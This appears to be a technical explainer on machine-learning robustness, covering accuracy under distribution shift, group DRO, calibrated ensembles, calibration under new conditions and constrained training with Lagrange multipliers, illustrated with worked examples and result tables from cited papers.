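An attacker searches for the small change that a particular model handles worst. A new camera or user group can change the inputs much more, but nobody has chosen the change to exploit the model's weaknesses. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, use a simple example to show why this matters. Inputs from two classes scatter around the centres μ and −μ with standard deviation σ. A shift moves the centres to αμ + βΔ and −(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a direction, and multiplies the standard deviation by γ. If a linear classifier with weights θ had accuracy a before the shift, its new accuracy is

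$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose a is 95%, α is 0.7, γ is 1, β/σ is 2 and the inputs have 100,000 features. A random Δ is then almost perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero and accuracy falls to about 87.5%. If an attacker instead points a Δ of the same size directly against θ, accuracy falls to 20%.

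When the shift Δ is random, all linear classifiers lie close to the same curve relating accuracy before the shift to accuracy after it, so a classifier that is more accurate than another before the shift is also more accurate afterwards. An attacker who knows the classifiers can break this pattern by choosing a Δ that hurts some much more than others. Robust accuracy at 8/255 doesn't measure accuracy on images from a new scanner, which may change many pixels by more than 8/255.

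### Accuracy on familiar and shifted data

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to Vision Transformers, and compared their accuracy on familiar and shifted data. They applied Φ⁻¹ to both accuracies and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for.

| Familiar data | Shifted data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new test set collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
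| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, also collected in a similar way | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with random noise | 0.44 |

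When R² is high, models can still lose accuracy on shifted data, but the loss is predictable. On CIFAR-10.2, training for longer, adding data or changing the model's size moved models along the fitted line but not off it. In such cases, improving accuracy on familiar data also improves it on shifted data.

Scans of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals were a clear exception. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals had anywhere from about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, to 95% at a new one, so the first figure alone could not predict which models would fail. The variation remained when Miller and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each model.

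Later work found that this relationship can reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report real datasets on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data did worse on shifted data. On such datasets, the common practice of keeping only the models with the best accuracy on familiar data would discard the best ones for shifted data.

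*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one reason that models with higher accuracy on familiar data can have lower accuracy on shifted data: the training data combines wrong labels with misleading features. In one experiment, the colour of a handwritten digit usually matched its label in training but did so less often in the shifted test. The two accuracies were negatively correlated when models memorised wrong labels in the training data. The correlation stayed positive when the labels were correct, or when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong ones.

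High accuracy on familiar inputs can also make it harder to detect inputs that belong to none of the known classes. In tests of 56 models, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of an ordinary ResNet-50, and then got worse. Training recipes with mixup and similar techniques raised accuracy but made the models' outputs for familiar and unfamiliar inputs more alike.

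### Fine-tuning that harms shifted accuracy

Engineers often adapt a model that somebody else has pretrained on a large, varied dataset. They can update all its weights, which is called full fine-tuning, or use a lighter method that trains only the last layer. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images and text, can also classify images without further training by comparing each one with phrases such as "photo of an apple".

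Full fine-tuning can teach a model to rely on features that are useful only on its new training data. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that learns the class "bear" from black bears and sloth bears, then has to recognise brown bears and polar bears. The sloth bear's shaggy mane helps the model in training, but the new bears don't have one. The paper compares full fine-tuning with training only the last layer on Entity-30 and Living-17, and with using CLIP unadapted on ImageNet.

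| Familiar data | Familiar accuracy, light | Familiar accuracy, full | Shifted data | Shifted accuracy, light | Shifted accuracy, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-30 | 90.7% | 93.6% | New subtypes | 63.2% | 60.7% |
| Living-17 | 97.0% | 96.9% | New subtypes | 82.2% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.7% | Artistic renditions | 77.5% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.7% | Sketches | 48.2% | 40.5% |
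| ImageNet | 68.4% | 81.7% | ImageNet-V2 | 61.9% | 71.5% |

Fine-tuning CLIP raised accuracy by 13 points on ImageNet and by almost ten on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs closely resemble ImageNet's, but lowered it by 25 points on artistic renditions. On Living-17, full fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 4.5 points on shifted data and did not raise it on familiar data.

The better choice depends on how often shifted inputs occur. If all the shifted inputs were artistic renditions, full fine-tuning would give higher overall accuracy as long as they made up less than about 35% of all inputs.

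CLIP's results may also overstate how well it handles new conditions. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues that the usual benchmarks for distribution shift are too easy for large pretrained models, possibly because similar images were in their training data.

### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence on the model. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

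$$\min_\theta\; \max_g\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(x,y;\theta)\mid \text{group } g\bigr]$$

In the Waterbirds dataset, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a model can do well by looking at the background. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) gives more weight to the exceptions, which form two groups: waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The original version requires group labels, but newer variants can work without them.

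Kumar and colleagues report results for models trained both ways. The MNLI task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the CivilComments task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic.

| Dataset | Familiar accuracy, ordinary | Familiar accuracy, group DRO | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary | Worst-group accuracy, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
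| MNLI | 82.9% | 81.5% | 65.5% | 77.4% |
| CivilComments | 92.8% | 86.3% | 56.8% | 84.2% |
| Waterbirds | 88.3% | 93.2% | 60.4% | 88.1% |

On MNLI, group DRO lowered accuracy on familiar data by 1.4 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 12 points. On CivilComments, the loss was 6.5 points and the gain was 27, while on Waterbirds both accuracies rose. The table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, so the small loss on MNLI may be partly due to chance.

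The drop in average accuracy on CivilComments comes from the other groups. If the same group is worst for both models and makes up 5% of the comments, its 27-point gain adds about 1.4 points to the average. Accuracy on the other 95% must then fall by about 8.3 points to lower the average by 6.5.

### Calibrating two models and averaging them

An engineer can combine a standard model with one that copes better with shift, rather than choosing between them. In this subsection, "robust" means robust to shift, not to attacks. Kumar and colleagues' method has two steps and needs no shifted data.

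1. Using 500 labelled familiar examples, the engineer chooses a temperature for each model that makes its average confidence equal its accuracy.
2. For each new input, the system averages the two models' probabilities and picks the most probable class.

Temperature scaling cannot change a single model's answers, but it can change the answers obtained by averaging models' probabilities, because without calibration the more overconfident model has too much influence. Suppose the standard model gives "not melanoma" a probability of 0.99, and the robust model gives "melanoma" 0.8. The average gives "not melanoma" 0.595. If calibration lowers the standard model's 0.99 to 0.7 and leaves the robust model unchanged, the average gives "melanoma" 0.55.

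A simplified analysis shows when the combination should work. Suppose both models are calibrated, the two classes are equally common, and the models' outputs are independent once the true class is known. If s and r are the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), that the standard and robust models give to "melanoma", the correct log-odds given both outputs are s + r. For example, probabilities of 70% and 80% combine to about 90%. Kumar and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the outputs is more accurate on familiar data. Under shift, how well the combination works depends on what happens to the clues that the standard model uses.

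| Standard model's clues | Correct log-odds after the shift | Accuracy when using s + r |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker, to the same degree as the robust model's | τ(s + r) | Best possible from the two outputs |
| Missing, so s = 0 | αr | Same as the robust model |
| Reversed | αr − βs | Between the two models |

Here τ, α and β are positive numbers. When the clues are weaker, s + r has the wrong size but the right sign, so the combination can give the best answers even though its confidence is wrong. (The proof adds log-odds, whereas the method averages probabilities, which worked slightly more reliably on shifted data.)

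Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 11 natural shifts, including new countries, cameras and animal species. The uncalibrated averages in the table below are calculated from their results for each dataset.

| Model | Familiar accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7% | 65.2% |
| Robust | 86.8% | 72.3% |
| Average without calibration | 89.9% | 73.4% |
| Average with calibration | 90.3% | 74.5% |

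The calibrated average was more accurate than either model on both familiar and shifted data, so on average there was no trade-off between the two. On Entity-30, it reached 93.7% on familiar data, slightly better than full fine-tuning, and 64.7% on shifted data, slightly better than last-layer training.

Calibration accounts for about half of the average's 2.2-point lead over the robust model on shifted data. Most of that half comes from one test, in which models trained on sketches classified photographs. There, calibration raised the average's accuracy from 78.7% to 86.1%. On the other ten shifts, it added a mean of about 0.4 points.

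Running two models takes twice the computing time of running one, so it is fairer to compare the mixed pair with an average of two robust models. On six datasets, the mixed pair did better mainly on familiar data, where its accuracy was 91.8%, against 89.7% for the two robust models. On shifted data, the figures were 76.5% and 76.2%.

The calibrated average worked less well on MNLI, CivilComments and Waterbirds, where features that usually predict the right label predict the wrong one in the worst group. The reported averages imply a mean worst-group accuracy of about 75%, compared with 83% for group DRO and 61% for ordinary training. The calibrated average kept its accuracy on familiar data, at 89.0%, but lost about a third of group DRO's worst-group gain over ordinary training. It can also do worse than the robust model when the mix of classes changes substantially.

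### Calibration on shifted data

Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that models calibrated on familiar data can still have poor uncertainty estimates on shifted data. Kumar and colleagues' own results show the same pattern. After temperature scaling, the standard models had an average ECE of 0.016 on familiar data and 0.113 on shifted data, while the robust models had 0.023 and 0.068.

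Comparing two models' confidence may not show which one to trust. For example, a standard model and a robust model classified land cover from satellite measurements, using calibration data from outside Africa. In Africa, the standard model had an average confidence of 72.0% and an accuracy of 55.7%. The robust model was less confident, at 66.0%, but more accurate, at 60.4%.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared possible remedies in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs and wildlife pictures, and tested them on natural shifts, such as images from new scanners and countries. They combined five training losses with ten ways of adjusting confidence after training, and measured ECE and the Brier score.

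Fine-tuning a large pretrained model instead of training from scratch improved calibration on both familiar and shifted data, as did averaging several models. Special training losses gave no consistent benefit once the engineer also adjusted confidence after training. Without that adjustment, combining label smoothing with a penalty on very confident predictions worked best, with the lowest ECE on shifted data in seven of the eight tasks among models trained from scratch. Models trained with different losses had similar accuracy.

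For single models, the most effective adjustment was outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images to the calibration set. Roschewitz and colleagues added about one photograph of a texture for every ten ordinary calibration images and assigned each of these photographs equal probability for every class. They then fitted the temperature as usual. A more complicated method, which gives each image its own temperature, did no better when both used the texture photographs.

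A simple example shows how outlier exposure works. Suppose a two-class model gives every answer the same confidence and is right on 90% of familiar images. With 1,000 familiar calibration images, the best confidence is 0.9. Adding 100 textures with targets of 0.5 lowers it to

$$\frac{1000\times 0.9 + 100\times 0.5}{1100} \approx 0.864.$$

If accuracy on shifted data is 75%, the expected calibration error (ECE) on that data falls from 0.15 to 0.114, but the ECE on familiar data rises from zero to 0.036. In the experiments, outlier exposure improved calibration on shifted data and often worsened it on familiar data. For single models, the improvement often outweighed the loss. Among single models fine-tuned from large pretrained models, temperature scaling with textures had the lowest average of the shifted and familiar calibration errors on six of the eight tasks.

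When several models were averaged, outlier exposure increased calibration error on familiar data and, in several tasks, on shifted data too. One likely reason is that averaging already lowers confidence, so the textures lower it too far. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend applying ordinary temperature scaling, without textures, to each model before averaging. Scaling after averaging gave better calibration on familiar data in several tasks but worse calibration on shifted data.

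### Why one temperature is not enough

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, point out that an ensemble can be uncertain because each member is unsure or because confident members disagree. Disagreement usually grows on unfamiliar inputs. A single temperature applied after averaging cannot adjust the two separately, so it may leave the ensemble underconfident on familiar inputs and overconfident on unfamiliar ones. They fit two numbers instead:

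$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(1-c_2)\,\bar f(x) + c_2\, f_s(x)}{c_1}\right)$$

Here f_s(x) is the vector of logits from member s, and f̄(x) is the average of these vectors across members. The constant c₁ acts as a temperature, and c₂ increases or reduces disagreement among members.

Suppose two ensemble members give log-odds of 2.0 and 2.2 on a familiar input, and 1.1 and 3.1 on an unfamiliar one. Averaging their confidences gives 89% for the familiar input and 85% for the unfamiliar one. Setting c₂ to 3 and c₁ to 1 leaves the familiar confidence at 89% but lowers the unfamiliar one to 64%. On text classification, Heiss and colleagues report up to 15% lower log loss than existing methods. But with three or more members, changing c₂ can change the ensemble's answers, so an engineer should check accuracy too.

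This approach also requires the members to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, which does not always happen. In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Blaser and Buanes (2025) tested six methods on artificial data with known true probabilities. All six were well calibrated, but none of the four neural network methods consistently became more uncertain away from the training data. These four included an ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout.

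### What old calibration data no longer guarantee

A temperature fitted on old data does not ensure that confidence matches accuracy under new conditions. Suppose a clinic automatically files every result with at least 90% confidence, expecting an error rate of at most 10%. After it installs a new scanner, the error rate among those results could be 25%, even if it files the same number of results.

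A conformal threshold has the same limitation, because its guarantee requires new inputs to be exchangeable with the calibration data. The skin-lesion system described earlier included every class with a probability of at least 0.15, which gave 90% set coverage. If a new camera causes the model to give the true class a probability below 0.15 on a quarter of lesions, set coverage falls to 75%. The sets may stay small, so users could not tell from their size that coverage had fallen.

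A weaker guarantee still holds if only a few inputs are new. If 5% of images come from the new camera, the sets' coverage across all images is still at least 0.95 × 90% = 85.5%. However, there is no guarantee for patients photographed with the new camera, and the system could miss the right answer for all of them.

Without new labels, an engineer can estimate which models are more accurate by checking how often models give the same answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement ranked models almost correctly on two shifted datasets, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979 (1 would be perfect), although calibration was much worse than on ImageNet. But a ranking does not show whether even the best model is accurate enough. The engineer needs labelled examples from the new conditions to check that and to fit a new temperature or threshold.

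## Training a model under constraints

Several of the training methods described so far, including TRADES, add a weighted term to the loss, and an engineer must find the weight by trial and error. Engineers can instead state each requirement as a limit and let the training program adjust the loss weights until the model meets it. This makes the requirement explicit and can save training runs, but the adjustments can fail to converge, and in one prominent experiment a fixed weight did about as well.

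### Limits instead of weights

Suppose a hospital wants the most accurate skin-lesion classifier that misses at most 5% of melanomas. In general, the engineer's problem is

$$\min_\theta\; f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(\theta)\le \varepsilon_i \;\text{ for every requirement } i.$$

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the loss on the main task, g_i is a measured quantity such as the share of melanomas missed, and ε_i is the constraint level, 5% in this example. A model is feasible if it meets every constraint, and the hospital can't use an infeasible model, however accurate it is.

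Most engineers instead minimise a single sum,

$$f(\theta) + \sum_i c_i\, g_i(\theta),$$

with fixed penalty weights c_i. The 5% limit no longer appears anywhere in the problem.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable. They have three objections:

- There may be no weight for which minimising the sum gives the best feasible model.
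- A weight does not determine in advance what level the model will reach, so engineers have to train the model repeatedly to find a suitable one. A weight that works for one network or dataset may fail on another, and several weights have to be tuned together.
- Weights make it easy to relax a requirement without anyone noticing. Raising the limit on missed melanomas from 5% to 6% is a visible decision, whereas lowering a weight from 3 to 2 looks like routine tuning.

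The first objection doesn't apply when f and all the g_i are convex, meaning roughly that their graphs curve upwards like a bowl. Some set of weights then gives the right answer, although the engineer still has to find it. But the loss of a neural network is not a convex function of its parameters.

### A problem that no fixed penalty solves

Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the first objection with a one-variable problem. The aim is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.6, where 0.6 is the constraint level. Over this range cos x falls and sin x rises as x increases, so the solution is the largest x the constraint allows, about 0.644, where sin x = 0.6 and cos x = 0.8.

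The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. The table gives its value at three points for three weights.

| x | cos x | sin x | c = 0.5 | c = 0.75 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.644 (the right answer) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 2 |
| π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 |

The penalised curve always arches upwards between the ends of the range, so its lowest point is always at one end. If the weight is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which violates the constraint. Above 1 it moves to 0, which satisfies the constraint by a wide margin but gives the worst value of cos x, and at exactly 1 the two ends tie. With c = 0.75, the right answer is the highest point on the curve.

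The number 0.75 is the constraint's multiplier, the rate at which the objective improves as the constraint is relaxed. For a level ε, it is

$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}},$$

which is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 here. If the level rises from 0.6 to 0.61, the best value of cos x falls from 0.8 to 0.7924. The improvement is 0.0076, close to the predicted 0.75 × 0.01 = 0.0075.

A constraint's multiplier therefore measures how fast the best achievable objective improves as the constraint is relaxed. Suppose the hospital minimises the overall error rate, and the limit on missed melanomas has a multiplier of 0.2. Allowing one more percentage point of missed melanomas would then lower the overall error rate by about 0.2 points. A constraint that the best model meets with room to spare has a multiplier of zero, so relaxing it slightly would gain nothing. The multiplier is accurate only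 for small changes, and if the objective is cross-entropy, it measures the improvement in cross-entropy, not accuracy.

### The cost of tuning a penalty

To illustrate the second objection, Ramirez and colleagues trained a small digit-recognition network that could keep at most 50% of its weights. They added a penalty on the share of weights kept, trained with a very low and a very high penalty, then narrowed the range step by step.

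| Run | Penalty weight | Weights kept | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.032 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

It took seven penalised runs to get within one percentage point of 50%. The paper cites Gallego-Posada and colleagues (2022) for the claim that a constrained method needs only one run. A penalised run took about 8.2 minutes and a constrained one 8.3, so the constrained method would save about 49 of the 57 minutes.

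However, the engineer might not have needed all seven runs. Ramirez and colleagues kept searching because removing too many weights can harm performance, but the table shows no such harm. The second model kept only a quarter of its weights and was as accurate as the first. The engineer could have stopped there with a model well inside the limit, which the seventh model slightly exceeds. The table covers only training images, though, and accuracy might differ more on new ones.

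Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points, split evenly between classes 0 and 1, and required its average predicted probability for class 0 to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as penalty weights and as step sizes for a multiplier that changes during training.

| Training | Average probability of class 0 | Training accuracy |
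|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50.0% | 99.75% |
| Penalty weight 1 | 54.2% | 99.5% |
| Penalty weight 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.0% |
| Changing multiplier | 70.0% | 84.25% |

The requirement itself lowers accuracy by 15.5 percentage points, because only half the data points belong to class 0. Overshooting the 70% target by five percentage points lowers accuracy by another ten. None of the 20 penalty weights produced a result within one percentage point of the target, while 15 of the 20 step sizes did. The multiplier settled at 1.83, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might have found a penalty weight between 1 and 2.15 that also worked. The experiment therefore shows only that a step size is easier to choose than a penalty weight.

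### How the multiplier changes during training

The simplest constrained method works with the Lagrangian, which adds each constraint's violation to the objective, weighted by its multiplier:

$$L(\theta,\lambda) = f(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\bigl(g_i(\theta)-\varepsilon_i\bigr).$$

All multipliers usually start at zero. The training program then alternates between two updates:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(g_i(\theta)-\varepsilon_i)\bigr), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\lambda),$$

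where η and α are step sizes. With a level of 0.6 and η = 0.3, a measured value of 0.7 raises the multiplier by 0.03, and a value of 0.5 lowers it by 0.03. While the model violates a constraint, the constraint gains weight. When there is slack, it loses weight and the model can concentrate on its main task.

The method updates the model as in penalised training, using the current multipliers as the penalty weights. It works with ordinary training software, and it added about 5% to the computing time in the 400-point experiment and under 2% for the digit network. A very small η fails because the multiplier grows too slowly. In the 400-point experiment, the initial violation was 0.2, so 10,000 updates with η = 0.0001 raised the multiplier to only about 0.2, compared with the required 1.83.

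These updates don't always converge. In the cosine problem, the multiplier starts to rise only after x has passed the limit, and x keeps increasing until the multiplier is large enough to reverse it. The multiplier then keeps rising until x returns to the limit, and by then it is so large that it pushes x far below. Ramirez and colleagues found that, depending on the level, x either oscillated around the answer or got stuck at one end of the range.

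Damping makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as to the accumulated ones. In simplified form, after t updates the multiplier is

$$\lambda_t = \max\Bigl(0,\; \eta\sum_{s\le t}(g_s-\varepsilon) + \kappa\,(g_t-\varepsilon)\Bigr).$$

Engineers call this rule a proportional–integral (PI) controller. The κ term starts correcting x as soon as it passes the limit and weakens as soon as x returns.

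The amount of damping the cosine problem needs depends on the curvature of the Lagrangian. At the right answer, the second derivative of cos x + λ sin x is −0.8 − 0.75 × 0.6 = −1.25. Because this is negative, the answer is a local maximum, and gradient descent moves away from it. Damping adds κ cos²x, or 0.64κ, to the second derivative, which makes the answer a local minimum once κ exceeds about 2. Ramirez and colleagues used the equivalent of κ = 12 and reached the right answer at every level they tested, from 0.1 to 0.8. Adding a squared penalty on violations to the Lagrangian, known as the augmented Lagrangian method, has the same effect.

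In deep learning, the measured violations are also noisy. If 5% of images are melanomas, a batch of 128 contains about six, and one more miss changes the measured miss rate by about 17 percentage points. One remedy is to update the multipliers less often, using more data each time. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (Chamon, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) updated them once per pass through the training data.

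### Smooth stand-ins for accuracy and ECE

Gradient descent relies on measuring how a small change in the model's weights affects each requirement. Accuracy is not a useful measure of this effect. If a yes-or-no classifier gives a melanoma a probability of 0.45, raising this to 0.46 brings the model closer to the right answer but leaves its accuracy unchanged.

A common solution is to replace the count of right answers with a smooth function of the probability p given to the true class:

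$$s(p) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(p-0.5)}}$$

| Probability of the true class | Counts as right | Stand-in, a = 8 | Stand-in, a = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Increasing *a* brings the values closer to the true count, but it also makes the function almost flat except near 0.5, so most examples provide no useful gradient.

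Chamon and colleagues used a = 8 in a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They required the share of defendants predicted to reoffend in each racial group to be at most one percentage point above the overall share. They used the stand-in only to update the model and the actual counts to update the multipliers, so the multipliers kept rising until the real requirement was met. Without the constraint, the share for African-Americans was almost 14 points above the overall share. With it, the share was 1.5 points above on test data, slightly over the limit. Overall accuracy was almost the same.

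A model can satisfy a stand-in constraint without meeting the real requirement. In the 400-point experiment, the constrained classifier gave class 0 an average probability of 70%. It made 63 errors, and even if all of them were class 1 points assigned to class 0, it assigned at most 263 points, or 66%, to that class. An engineer who wanted 70% of the points assigned to class 0 would have needed a different constraint.

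Cross-entropy is a conservative substitute for a yes-or-no classifier's error rate. When the classifier is wrong, it has given the true class a probability of at most 0.5, so the loss on that example is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The error rate therefore can't exceed the average loss divided by 0.69. Keeping the average loss below 0.0345 guarantees an error rate of at most 5% on the same data, but it also rules out many models that meet the 5% limit with a higher loss.

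The expected calibration error (ECE) is awkward for a different reason. It changes smoothly while every prediction stays in its confidence group, but jumps when a prediction crosses into another. One remedy is to let predictions near a boundary count partly towards both groups. Another is to limit the Brier score of the model's confidence in its answers, because

$$\mathrm{ECE} \le \sqrt{\text{Brier score}}.$$

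This bound can be very loose. The 100 predictions in the first calibration example had a Brier score of 0.218, which guarantees only an ECE of at most 0.47, but the actual ECE was 0.11.

A calibration constraint also requires data that the model was not trained on. A large network that has memorised its training images can reach a training ECE of zero by assigning 100% confidence to every answer, so a constraint on the training ECE would encourage overconfidence. Leaving calibration out of training and applying temperature scaling afterwards is often simpler.

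### What the theory guarantees

Despite the cosine problem, constrained training of neural networks can come with guarantees if the model is flexible enough. Chamon and Ribeiro showed this in 2020 for losses that are convex functions of the model's output, such as cross-entropy. Chamon and colleagues later extended the theory to other losses.

The argument considers the model's outputs instead of its weights. A convex loss on the average of two networks' outputs is no higher than the average of their losses. If a single network can closely approximate any such average, then mixing the outputs of a network that does well on the main task with those of one that does well on the constraint gives a reasonable compromise. The trade-off between the two goals then has almost none of the arched shape that made the penalty fail in the cosine problem.

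The theory makes four main assumptions:

- Each loss changes gradually, by at most M times the change in the model's output. Counts of right and wrong answers don't satisfy this.
- There is enough data. For every model the training could produce, the average loss on N examples is within ζ of the true average.
- The family of models is rich enough for a single model to imitate any average of models to within ν.
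- Some model meets every constraint with slack.

For non-convex losses, the theory also requires a finite number of classes, no single input that occurs with positive probability, and a technical condition on how functions can be combined. It then guarantees, with high probability, that minimising the Lagrangian at the best multipliers has a solution for which

$$\text{true value of constraint } i \;\le\; \varepsilon_i + \zeta_i,$$

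and that the optimal value of the Lagrangian differs from the best achievable task loss by at most (1 + Δ)(Mν + ζ). Δ is the total size of the multipliers, so strict requirements make the estimate of the task loss less certain. ζ shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, and a constraint on a small group has a larger ζ because it has fewer examples.

In practice, ζ can be too large to be useful. One of Chamon and colleagues' formulas for ζ depends on the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a family of models can fit. With a VC dimension of one million and 50,000 training examples, this formula gives a ζ of about 15 for a loss of at most 1. The theory therefore can't certify a particular large network, though it does explain why the method can work.

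It also doesn't guarantee that the final model is feasible. Chamon and colleagues prove only that a model chosen at random from all those saved during training is feasible on average over the random choice. The cosine problem shows why this may not be acceptable. Choosing x = π/2 60% of the time and x = 0 otherwise gives an average sin x of exactly 0.6 and an average cos x of 0.4, far better than 0.8, but every choice of π/2 breaks the limit of 0.6 because sin x is then 1.

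Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024), in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems*, show that stopping training at an arbitrary point risks producing a model that violates its constraints. They trained a model to predict reoffending, under constraints requiring that its predictions barely change when a defendant's recorded race or gender changed. After accuracy had settled, the model still violated at least one constraint in 85% of the training iterations they plotted.

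They then prove that, under stronger assumptions, any model that minimises the Lagrangian at the best multipliers comes close to meeting the constraints, and that richer models come closer. One of these assumptions is that no constraint nearly duplicates another. In their experiments, the final model met the constraints about as well as a randomly chosen saved model, and increasing the model's capacity reduced the largest violation by up to a factor of ten. An engineer can also save several copies late in training and discard any that violate the constraints.

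### When no model is feasible

A hospital may ask for a combination of accuracy, fairness and robustness that no available model can provide. Ramirez and colleagues note that a multiplier that never stops growing often means that the model can't meet its constraint. The work of Chamon and colleagues supports this. If losses lie between 0 and B, and some model beats every constraint by at least ξ, then the best multipliers add up to at most B/ξ. For example, if B = 1 and ξ = 0.02, they total at most 50.

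This limit doesn't apply to the values multipliers take during training. In one experiment by Chamon and colleagues, a multiplier rose above 200 early in training and ended below 0.5. An engineer should therefore look for multipliers that keep growing after the model has stopped improving. The engineer can then test the constraint directly by training the model only to reduce the violation. If the model still can't satisfy the constraint, the engineer needs a better model, more data or a different requirement. Chamon and colleagues also point out that a small sample can make a strict constraint look impossible when it isn't.

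If the requirements have to change, resilient constrained learning offers a systematic way to relax them. Each constraint level becomes ε_i + u_i, and the engineer attaches a cost h to the relaxations:

$$\min_{\theta,\,u\ge 0}\; f(\theta) + h(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i(\theta)\le\varepsilon_i+u_i.$$

At the optimum, the marginal penalty for relaxing a constraint equals its multiplier, which is the marginal improvement in the objective from relaxing it. Requirements that worsen the objective more are therefore relaxed more, unless the engineer has also set a higher penalty for relaxing them.

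Suppose a hospital wants at most 5% errors on ordinary images and at most 30% on attacked ones, but for every available model the two error rates add up to at least 45%. The limits have to rise by ten points in total. Let u₁ be the increase for ordinary images and u₂ the increase for attacked ones. Ignoring the task loss, minimizing 4u₁² + u₂² gives u₁ = 2 and u₂ = 8, so the new limits are 7% and 38%. If both increases were weighted equally, each limit would rise by five points. The hospital has to choose the weights, and it may refuse to relax some limits at all. The advantage over a penalty is that the new limits are explicit, so somebody can approve or reject them.

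### DALE and the accuracy of robust models

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, applied constrained training to the loss of clean accuracy that adversarial training causes. Their method, DALE, looks for the most robust model whose loss on unaltered images stays below a level ρ:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\bigl[L(x,y;\theta)\bigr]\le\rho.$$

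DALE also adds random noise to the search for harmful changes to each image. The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the usual attack limit of 8/255. The last three rows use DALE with a fixed weight on the clean loss instead of updating the multiplier. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.0% |
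| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
| DALE, level 0.5 | 86.0% | 48.4% |
| DALE, level 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, level 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| Fixed weight 0.5 | 86.5% | 46.8% |
| Fixed weight 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

At level 0.8, DALE was 1.2 points more accurate than standard adversarial training on clean images and two points more accurate on attacked ones, but its clean accuracy was nine points lower than that of ordinary training. Raising the level allows a higher clean loss, so clean accuracy falls and robust accuracy rises. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) reports the same pattern for the larger ResNet-50.

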